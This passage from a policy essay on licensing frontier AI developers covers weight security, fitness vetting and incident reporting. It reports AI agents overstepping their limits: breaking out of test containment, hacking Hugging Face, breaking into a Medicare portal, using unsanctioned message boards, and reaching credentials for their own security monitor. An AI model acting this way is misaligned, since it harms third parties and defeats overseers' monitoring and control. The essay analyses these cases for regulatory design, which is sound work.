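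The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but it does not yet include measures specific to this case. According to Transformer, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations in July 2026 and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), also scheduled talks on the SL3 and SL5 standards at a July workshop, and it published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) for comment the same month. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that NIST's security publications have a long history of becoming contract terms and regulators' expectations.

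### Checking without running the model

Other industries have decades of practice with security checks. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied how overseers check security at nuclear plants, chemical sites, defense contractors, health care organizations, cloud services and others. The strictest regime they sketch for AI is very nearly a license with a security condition. A developer would register, assess itself and submit a security plan. Officials would review the plan, inspect the site and keep auditing it, and could suspend operations if the developer failed to comply.

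The simplest check is an inspection of access controls. The developer lists every person and program able to read the weights. The inspector compares the list with the logs and tries to read the weights from an account that should be denied access. This is good at finding carelessness but poor at finding copies the developer has forgotten about, and less secure extra copies are among the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists.

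Inspectors can also use hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software running on it and a separate server releases the key to the weights only if the record matches an approved one. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a version called the Weight Custody Manifest, from the security company OPAQUE. The company says that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Its public test suite uses synthetic certificates, so passing it shows that the code's logic works but proves nothing about the machines in a particular data center. Even with better testing, an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge valid signatures.

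Penetration testers are hired to attack a developer's systems. A successful break-in is hard for the developer to dispute, but a failed attempt shows only that this team found no way in with the budget and time it had. The test is therefore most informative at SL2 and SL3, where a good commercial team resembles the real attacker. No commercial team resembles 1,000 state experts, which is a reason to use government testers, as Mitch and colleagues suggest.

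RAND's estimates are for single operations, and the risk of a breach grows with repeated attempts. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance of breaching a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant danger, which is why vetting matters. The SL5 draft calls for baseline checks in the lowest tier and interviews with the employee and their references in the highest two. Such checks can expose a false résumé but can't predict who will later take a bribe or give in to blackmail. A private employer also can't search intelligence files as a government can.

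An inspection covers only the day of the visit. Continuous auditing covers the time between visits, using software that records every access and flags unusual ones. An intruder who controls the log can edit it, so SL4 protects the records in hardware. Even then, a clean log is weak evidence that no state has broken in, because most state intrusions go undiscovered for years, according to RAND.

These checks examine protections rather than harm, so they avoid the main problem with capability tests. It is less clear whether they reduce theft. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes produce the best security, because regulated organizations publish little about how well their defenses perform. The case for a weight-security condition therefore rests mostly on the reasoning that thieves can't misuse weights they can't reach.

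The evidence is clearer on how such regimes fail. The US office that enforces health-data security lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. Because the federal program for approving cloud services was slow, some agencies used services it had not approved. The chemical-site security program lost its legal authority in 2023. An AI licensing office would have only a few developers to oversee, but it would compete with them for security specialists.

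### What the rules ask and what developers do

The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure, but does not specify a level. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to withstand, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, provides sample wording for a company's framework but leaves some sections as placeholders. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. A regulator in either place can ask whether a company did what it promised, but the company has considerable freedom to decide what to promise.

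Company policies usually tie security to capability. Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025 recommended RAND security levels for specific dangerous capabilities, including SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had raised its protections for Claude Opus 4 to a standard aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Under both policies, the company decides when a model is capable enough to require stronger security.

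There is very little public evidence about which security levels developers meet. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by the commentator attacksurfaceai, estimates that frontier developers are at roughly SL3, but no published audit supports this. In August, RAND published a timetable of six to 12 months for reaching SL3, which suggests that at least some developers had not yet reached it. Two years earlier, RAND (2024) found that none of the measures it considered most urgent was widely in place.

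The known breaches give some reason for doubt. attacksurfaceai describes an incident in April 2026 in which unauthorized people used access Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model without permission is different from copying its weights, so the incident doesn't show that a thief could have taken them. But SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, and a contractor that lets unauthorized people in doesn't meet that requirement. The audits that Illinois will require from January may provide the first regular outside evidence, if auditors examine weight security closely and the public can see the results.

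### How secure is secure enough?

A published list of 262 controls does well on three of the four questions. Applicants can read it in advance, inspectors can apply it to every developer in the same way, and it bears directly on theft. Choosing the security level is harder, because whether a license should demand SL3 or SL5 depends on what a thief could do with the weights. Validated capability tests would show that if they existed. RAND says its levels help match measures to attackers but don't determine which attackers a given model must withstand. The SL5 draft leaves that choice to the developer, which designates the models that have crossed a capability threshold.

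Supporters of a security condition have a good reply about timing. Thiergart and colleagues stress that developers have to plan special buildings and chips years ahead. Even a perfect test of the finished model would come too late to decide how to build the data center. A regulator who wants SL5 in 2029 has to choose it now, based on what developers expect their models to do.

A leading model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train will attract criminals and industrial spies whether or not it can help anyone build a weapon. That is enough reason to require SL3, which is designed to protect against such attackers. The license should not leave security to commercial self-interest because, as Mitch and colleagues note, firms underinvest in it when a breach would hurt outsiders more than themselves.

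Neither reply is enough to justify requiring SL5. The most capable states might want a leading model for its commercial value alone, but whether stopping them warrants isolated networks and constant supervision depends heavily on the damage they could do with it. RAND suggests applying strong measures by default to potentially risky models until someone has assessed them. But "potentially risky" could describe every new frontier model for as long as the tests remain poor. The measures that RAND's experts disputed most would also reduce productivity the most, so applying them unnecessarily would slow developers' work substantially.

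### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A license that required SL3 for every covered model would forbid this, since a developer cannot both secure weights and publish them. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. A legislature could therefore ban open release of the most capable models without debating it, by adopting what looks like a routine security rule.

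Some people would welcome the ban. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that a law can't both allow anyone to publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. He was writing about the FRONTIER Act, whose opponents feared that a regulator might later lower its thresholds to cover open models. The practices of open developers strengthen his case. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released since the start of 2025. Only one met all four evaluation practices that the paper proposes, and most met none.

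Microsoft and Nvidia take a more moderate view in a joint paper. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes their position that openness "alone does not determine an AI system's risk", which also depends on the use and the safeguards around it. They concede that the original developer can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere once others hold the weights. Nvidia has an interest in the answer because it sells chips to many of the companies that would run these models, but the two companies are right that openness alone doesn't determine risk. Most open models are too weak to matter to a licensing authority, and outsiders can inspect and adapt them in ways that a closed service doesn't allow.

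Defenders of open release also argue that a US license can't stop a Chinese company from posting its weights. If a comparable foreign model is already available, they say, keeping an American one closed protects nobody and may move users to the foreign one. The EU's Code of Practice partly reflects this reasoning. It exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, and the commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights.

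That exemption would work well in a license because it requires much less than a validated test. The regulator only has to compare two models, which existing tests can do roughly, and need not predict how much harm either would cause. However, the strongest open model anywhere sets the threshold for every licensee. A single foreign developer could remove the duty from many licensed models at once, and if its own model were dangerous, the regulator could not use the license to restrict it.

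A developer can also support both strict security and open release without contradicting itself. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model gains an advantage nobody else knows about, while publication gives the model to defenders at the same time as attackers. This argument is persuasive when defenders can use a model quickly, for example to find and fix software flaws. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, where a vaccine may take far longer to develop than the attack.

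Encryption tied to approved hardware offers a partial compromise. With a scheme like OPAQUE's, a bank or a government could run a model in its own data center while the developer kept control of the key. That would satisfy customers who mainly want to keep their data on their own premises. It would do little for researchers who want to study the model's internals, or for small firms without approved hardware.

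A license would therefore have to treat securing weights and publishing them as separate decisions. Inspectors can check whether weights are secure by examining buildings, logs and staff. The regulator can't decide whether to allow publication without some idea of how dangerous the model would be if anyone could use it, which a data center inspection can't provide.

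## Can a regulator judge whether a developer is fit to hold a license?

An inspector can check a data center's locks and logs, but most of what a regulator knows about a frontier model comes from its developer. The developer counts its own training compute, reports its own incidents and writes its own safety plan. If the developer lies, or can't do what it promises, the other license conditions are much less effective.

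A fitness condition concerns the applicant itself, and usually covers its honesty, competence, financial soundness, record of obeying the law, and ownership. Financial soundness matters because a company close to bankruptcy is tempted to skip precautions, and ownership matters because an owner can overrule the managers the regulator interviewed.

### How bank supervisors vet people

Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has decided who may sit on the boards of the euro area's largest banks. Under the ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), a director needs enough experience, a good reputation, independence from conflicting interests and enough time for the job, and the board as a whole must have the right mix of skills.

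The bank has the main responsibility for choosing suitable people. It sends the supervisors a questionnaire and a résumé, and confirms that the candidate can do the job. Supervisors then assess experience in two stages. They first compare the candidate's career with published thresholds, and presume that anyone who meets them has enough experience unless something suggests otherwise. Supervisors look more closely at candidates who fall short, and the bank can point to other strengths that make up for the gap. The ECB can attach conditions to an approval and reassess a director when new facts emerge.

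This method works for experience because supervisors can count years and positions. They have no such measure for honesty, and the ECB acknowledges that every case depends on the individual situation and "supervisory judgement".

PwC Legal reports that the ECB received notice of 1,557 fit and proper assessments in 2024. Supervisors also vet new banks and anyone buying a large stake in an existing one. In 2025 the ECB received 14 applications for banking licenses and 110 notices of large shareholdings. Applicants withdrew one license application and three shareholding notices that year because the assessment was negative. The small number of withdrawals doesn't show whether the vetting works, because unsuitable people may rarely apply if they expect to fail, or they may apply and pass.

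### Character in nuclear licensing

The U.S. Code's *License applications* section lets the nuclear regulator require whatever information it needs to judge an applicant's technical and financial qualifications, character and citizenship, though the law does not define character.

Under the traditional procedure for licensing a reactor, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, an applicant first gets a construction permit and builds the reactor. It then applies for an operating license, which the regulator can grant only if it finds that the reactor will adequately protect public health and safety. By then the regulator has watched the applicant run a large and dangerous project for years, which is better evidence of its character than a list of its qualifications.

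Investigators found that construction staff had intimidated quality inspectors at the South Texas Project, a pair of reactors that Houston Lighting & Power was building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ruled in 1980 that it could refuse a license solely because an owner had given up responsibility for its project or failed to stay informed about it. Houston Lighting & Power replaced its main contractor. In 1984, after long hearings on the company's character and competence, a licensing board found no grounds for refusal. The inquiry was useful mainly because it pressured the company to change.

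### Britain's approved persons

Before the financial crisis, Britain vetted its bankers through a system of individual registration and standards for directors, senior managers and customer-facing staff (Anderson, 2013, *UK Government Considers Radical Changes to Approved Persons Regime*). The system did not prevent the bank failures of 2008 and 2009, and in 2013 the government accepted a parliamentary commission's conclusion that it had failed.

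Much of the commission's criticism was about what happened after approval. As Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2013) summarized it, senior bankers claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions when things went wrong, and regulators had little realistic prospect of acting against them. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Treasury committee, later said the Co-operative Bank's troubles had exposed "fundamental flaws" in the same regime, according to COVER's *Tyrie calls on FCA to scrap approved persons regime for advisers*.

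The reformers kept advance approval but added personal responsibility. IAS Plus' *Bank of England and FCA report on Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013) lists written statements in which senior people accept specific duties, and formal handovers when they leave. The commission also proposed a crime of reckless misconduct in managing a bank. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?* (2013), prosecutors would use it only against senior people in the most serious cases, such as a failure that cost taxpayers heavily.

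The British bank failures are weaker evidence against vetting than they seem, because nobody knows how many worse bankers it kept out. But the regulator had approved the people who ran the failed banks, and it then struggled to establish which of them was responsible. An AI license could adopt Britain's remedy and name an executive responsible for each safety duty. This would not predict how executives will behave, but it would make it harder for them to excuse a failure by saying they didn't know about it.

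### Do past violations predict later ones?

Better evidence comes from industries where violations are common enough to study. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Of the 23 kinds of disclosure on an adviser's public record, they counted six as misconduct, including criminal offenses and disputes resolved in the customer's favor. About 7% of advisers had such a record. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm, place and time. Advisers were also more than twice as likely to offend if their firm's executives had records of misconduct.

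Even this strong a relationship would not justify banning everyone with a record. Roughly 1% of advisers commit recorded misconduct in a year. Past offenders do so at five times that rate, which means about 95% of them commit none in a given year. A ban would also miss nearly two-thirds of new cases, because past offenders make up only 7% of advisers and so account for about 35% of new cases.

Mining is closer to the AI case because the outcome that matters is a fatal accident. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) compared the records of 24,910 US mines from 2006 to 2017 with fatal accidents in the following year, adjusting for hours worked. Each additional near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident, and each additional injury with 2% to 4% higher odds, except for permanently disabling injuries, which had no significant association.

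Ten extra near misses would therefore raise the odds by about a third. But there were only 413 fatal events in those 12 years, among roughly 14,000 mines at any one time, so the average mine's yearly chance was about one in 400. Ten more near misses would raise it to about one in 300, which is useful to know, but few officials would close a mine over that difference.

The results also change with the data. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore had studied an overlapping set of mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that disabling injuries predicted deaths but minor injuries did not. Only near misses predicted deaths in both studies.

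In some industries, a better reported safety record has gone with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research in construction in which efforts to push low injury numbers close to zero made deaths more likely. In commercial aviation, more reported incidents went with fewer deaths. One explanation is that pressure for a clean record leads people to hide problems. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that injury rates do not effectively predict a site's risk of catastrophe.

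One reason may be that small and large accidents often have different causes. Bellamy studied 23,000 serious incidents and found that frequent minor accidents help to explain severe ones only when both involve the same hazard. For an AI developer, repeated small failures of the filter that blocks questions about weapons would be relevant to a large failure of that filter, but late tax payments would not.

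The kind of violation may matter more than the number. *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) reached this conclusion about citations from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) between 2003 and 2010. MSHA grades each violation by negligence, from low to "reckless disregard". For the most serious grades, it considers whether the operator had broken the same rule before, acted deliberately, and knew or should have known that it was breaking the law.

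Records also help regulators decide where to send inspectors. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, once chose some of its inspections at random, which let Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measure the effect of inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where inspections would help most. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, reports similar gains from choosing workplaces by predicted injuries instead of past injuries alone. A prediction too weak to justify refusing a license can still be good enough for choosing whom to inspect, because a mistake leads only to a wasted visit.

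### What a clean record is worth

Most applicants for an AI license will never have caused a disaster. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without one. If every release carries the same independent probability *p* of disaster, the chance of 20 clean releases is (1 − *p*)^20. The highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%*

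After 20 clean releases, the regulator can rule out only failure rates above about one release in seven. Much lower rates would still be alarming, and the regulator would have little evidence to tell them apart.

| Probability of disaster per release | Chance of 20 clean releases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 14% | 5% |

A developer whose releases each have a 5% chance of failure, 50 times a rival's 0.1%, would still have a clean record more than a third of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a regulator would need 299 clean releases. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the latest model is no more dangerous than the first.

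Minor breaches are more informative because a developer has many chances to commit them. Suppose a license requires 100 safety reports a year, and one developer files two late while another files 20 late. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of lateness is about 0.2% to 7% for the first developer and about 13% to 29% for the second. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the regulator can be confident that the second developer is worse at meeting its duties. It can be much less confident that the second developer is more likely to cause a disaster, because the evidence from mines only weakly supports inferring disaster risk from minor breaches, and the Texas City investigators rejected that inference.

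### Which facts could count against an AI developer?

The best-known American licensing proposal, the 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, would make licenses conditional on programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, but not on the applicant's character or record. A legislature that wanted a fitness condition could base it on four kinds of fact.

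| Fact | How a regulator could establish it | Main risk in counting it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to a regulator | Compare the statement with internal records from the same date | Treating an honest mistake as a lie |
| Enforcement order | Read the published decision of the court or agency | Penalizing large, old firms, which collect more orders |
| Ignored warning | Read dated messages, audit findings and managers' replies | Judging with hindsight, after one warning among many proved right |
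| Broken public commitment | Compare the published promise with what the company did | Rewarding companies that promise little |

Several of these risks can be reduced. The mining researchers adjusted for hours worked, and an AI regulator could adjust for the number of models a developer has released and how widely people use them. It could borrow MSHA's grades of negligence to distinguish lies from mistakes. It could count broken commitments only if they were made in documents that the law requires every large developer to publish, such as the safety frameworks required in California. If it also counted voluntary commitments, a developer's safest strategy would be to promise nothing specific.

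A regulator should take more care with incidents that a developer reports itself. Counting OpenAI's disclosures to METR against the company would have given it a reason to stop making them. Even for an incident as serious as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, a regulator judging fitness should ask what managers knew beforehand and what they did afterwards.

The regulator also needs access to the developer's own records. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a dispute over such access at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The agency was deciding which mines had a "pattern of violations", a status under which every significant violation leads to a closure order. Its head, Joe Main, announced that it would check accident and injury records itself instead of relying on what mines reported. Two coal companies, Massey and Peabody, refused to hand over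 the documents, citing privacy. MSHA issued citations, which the companies contested. A license could avoid such disputes by making access to records a condition from the start.

### Companies with no record

A company founded last year has no compliance history. Refusing it a license for that reason protects the companies already in the market, but ignoring the missing history lets a company with a bad record escape it by closing and reopening under a new name.

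The regulator can instead examine how a developer's executives, owners and senior engineers behaved in previous jobs. Egan and colleagues found that about half of financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed more people with misconduct records. A new AI company that hired managers dismissed elsewhere for hiding safety problems would deserve closer questioning.

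The rare-disaster calculation also helps newcomers. Twenty clean releases are only about 2.3 times as likely from a developer with a 1% failure rate as from one with a 5% rate, so an established company should get little credit for them. It should get more credit for its record on frequent duties, and a newcomer can start to build such a record under a two-step license like the nuclear one. The newcomer would first get permission to train a model under close supervision, and could apply to release it after the regulator had seen how the company handled reports, warnings and security. The drawback is that this would delay the newcomer's first release.

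### Fitness as a test of political favor

Words such as "character" give officials wide discretion, which they can use against companies they dislike. American broadcasting law and nuclear law use nearly the same words to require information about an applicant's citizenship, character and finances. In 1972, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Within months, people with ties to him challenged the license renewals of the company's Florida stations. The company kept the stations after an expensive fight.

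The official charge of "recklessness" against Anthropic in June 2026 raised a similar worry. The charge may have been fair, but the government had published no definition of recklessness against which Anthropic or anyone else could check its conduct. Every developer has unfixed bugs, so a hostile administration could make the same accusation against any of them.

A closed list of disqualifying facts would reduce the danger. The regulator could refuse a license only for a listed fact that occurred within a fixed number of years, such as a court judgment or a proven false statement. It would have to give written reasons, and the company could appeal. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would create an independent oversight body with strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. These rules make it harder for officials to favor a future employer, but they don't stop a president from pressuring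 them. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders would protect them better from that pressure.

A government could still abuse a closed list by choosing whom to investigate, because inspectors who look hard enough at one company will probably find something. US mining law limits that choice by requiring MSHA to inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. An AI regulator with about ten licensees could easily audit all of them on the same schedule.

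With a closed list and equal audits, applicants would know the criterion in advance and the regulator would apply it consistently. It would be harder to justify a particular threshold. No study shows whether a developer should lose its license after five late reports or fifty, and the mine researchers modeled risk as rising steadily with each incident, which gives no natural cutoff. The regulator could respond to minor breaches with more inspections first and restrictions later. But a single proven, deliberate lie about safety is enough to justify refusal, because the regulator would have to rely on the company's word for much of what it needs to know.

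## Can the ability to detect and report incidents be checked beforehand?

An honest developer can still mislead a regulator, because it may not know what its own models have done. A duty to report incidents covers only the ones that somebody at the company has found and recognized. Besides a promise to report, a regulator could require the applicant to show that it can notice an incident, work out what happened, and reach the right official while there is still time to act.

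Current laws require developers to report incidents but largely leave it to them to make sure they can detect and report them. California's law comes closest to addressing that ability. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer's published safety framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The law does not require anyone to verify that the system described works.

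### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused real harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. This is a working definition, since no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

The laws are narrower. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

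- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The first and third require a death or injury, while major property damage can be enough for the second. Only the last can apply before any harm occurs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the New York and Illinois definitions similarly. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" also requires harm, but covers more kinds of it: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

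| Jurisdiction | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | Take effect January 1, 2027 |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" under the Act. The voluntary Code of Practice sets two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm | In force |

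California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The EU Code's deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that fails to detect an incident therefore cannot miss either deadline, however short it is.

The harm requirement also leaves out the best-known incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research organization GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to anything models do during training, testing and internal use.

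Britain does not require AI developers to report incidents. On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this among ten gaps in the country's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on voluntary cooperation, which the committee said does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. The committee wants a law that makes them report near misses as well as incidents, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. On the same day, California's governor published expert recommendations that included wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A wider duty would have covered both of the cases below, but it would not have made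 anyone notice them sooner.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

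In November, a minister released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages that show how news of the break-in passed from person to person. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates in Australian time. The break-in happened on June 18, US time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | |
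| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 1 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 4 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 |

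The longest delay was the 54 days before anyone knew of the intrusion. Services Australia's systems missed it, and OpenAI found it during a review of "billions" of past runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI must have kept usable logs for the review to find anything, but it lacked a monitor that would have raised an alarm in June. Unlike a reporting deadline, a licensing condition on live monitoring of internal runs would have addressed this delay.

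A reporting deadline would have helped with the next 29 days. Under California's 15-day rule, OpenAI's notice would have been two weeks late, and under a 72-hour rule nearly four weeks late. Australia had no comparable duty for AI developers, though its government is now considering one. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to send a detailed account after its investigation, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting a complete account is understandable, but the flaw stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded it, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

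Early reports can be corrected later. Hugging Face published its first notice of the July attack while it was still working out the effects on customers. It added a full reconstruction on July 27 and corrected its account of third parties on July 30, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. California's statute lets developers amend their reports. Since September 11, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report later, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The act generally excludes standalone cloud services, but a license could require the same stages.

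The government caused the last part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox took tips from the public and attracted hoaxes, and that staff checked it once a day. The news took another eight days to reach the AI Safety Institute. A license can specify whom a developer should contact, but the regulator also has to respond to the report.

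### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, which noticed before OpenAI did. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, with roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

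Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19, OpenAI identified an attack on one of its own software repositories and began revoking stolen credentials. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

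Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been earlier signs. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that reviewed the agents' behavior, notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded those earlier events from its review, which therefore doesn't explain why nobody acted on them.

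Monitoring internal tests would probably have shortened this delay the most. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product. If it is right, the company had guardrails that worked but had not applied them where its least restricted models ran. Better triage, the sorting of alarms by urgency and cause, might have connected the agents' behavior in training with the stolen credentials. GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution of agents, so that a victim can tell whose agent it has caught. Hugging Face could then have contacted OpenAI a week earlier.

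### Inspections and drills

The ability to report has six parts, and a regulator can examine each of them before it grants a license. Inspectors can read the written arrangements, and a drill shows whether they work. The drill doesn't require the new model, since an older model or a simple script can simulate a misbehaving agent.

| Part | What an inspector can examine | What a drill can measure |
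|---|---|---|
| Logging | Whether logs cover training and internal tests as well as customers' use | How long staff need to find which agents contacted a given outside address |
| Detection | Which runs the monitors watch | The share of planted incidents that raise an alarm, and how soon |
| Triage | Records of past alarms and what staff did about them | Whether staff connect two alarms with the same cause |
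| A named person with authority | A written power to stop a run and notify officials, with deputies | Minutes from alarm to stopped run, at night or on a holiday |
| Preserved evidence | How long the company keeps logs, and whether agents can reach them | Whether a run from three months ago can be reconstructed |
| Channel to the regulator | Contact details and an agreed form | How long a test notice takes to reach someone who can act on it |

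Events in 2026 show why authority and evidence need separate checks. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on September 20. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The allegation is untested in court. If it is true, the failure was in the authority to stop the run rather than in detection. Axios reports that the agents in July could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with such access might be able to keep its actions from being monitored, so the logs that serve as evidence need to be stored where no agent can write to them.

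The number of runs makes triage difficult. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one run in 100,000. A billion runs would then produce 10,000 false alarms, and if the monitor also flagged 80 real incidents, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. An inspector who asks only whether a monitor exists will miss this problem. It is more useful to ask how many alarms each reviewer handles in a day and how many they close unread.

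Drills also provide evidence without waiting for real disasters, which are rare. By the same arithmetic as for clean releases, a developer that catches all 20 planted incidents can rule out missing more than about 14% of incidents like them. A regulator can plant 299 incidents for far less than it costs to release 299 models, and if the developer catches them all, the figure falls to 1%.

A drill tests only whether a developer can catch incidents like the planted ones, and a regulator can plant only what it has thought of. Before 2026, few would have thought to plant a secret message board. A more capable model may also hide its actions better than the script that stood in for it. Nobody appears to have shown that developers who do well in drills catch more real incidents. A drill is closer to what matters than a capability test because it measures the response itself, but it is not a validated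 test either.

Regulators have a reason to choose one detection time over another. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, so a one-week standard would not have shortened the intrusion, while a one-day standard would have cut it by more than half. One incident is a weak basis for a number, and faster models would call for a shorter time. Still, the regulator could explain the figure to an applicant without first saying how dangerous the applicant's model is.

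Licensing criteria could also start from existing text. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incident readiness in October. The same month, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defense official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

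### Why a count of incidents says so little

Once reports arrive, a regulator will be tempted to compare developers by the number they file. That number depends on three things:

*reports = incidents × share detected × share of those reported*

If one developer has 100 incidents and detects 20% of them, and another has 25 and detects 80%, each will file 20 reports if it reports everything it detects. The counts are the same even though the first developer has four times as many incidents. If it improved its monitoring to match the second's, it would file 80 reports and appear to have four times as many incidents as before.

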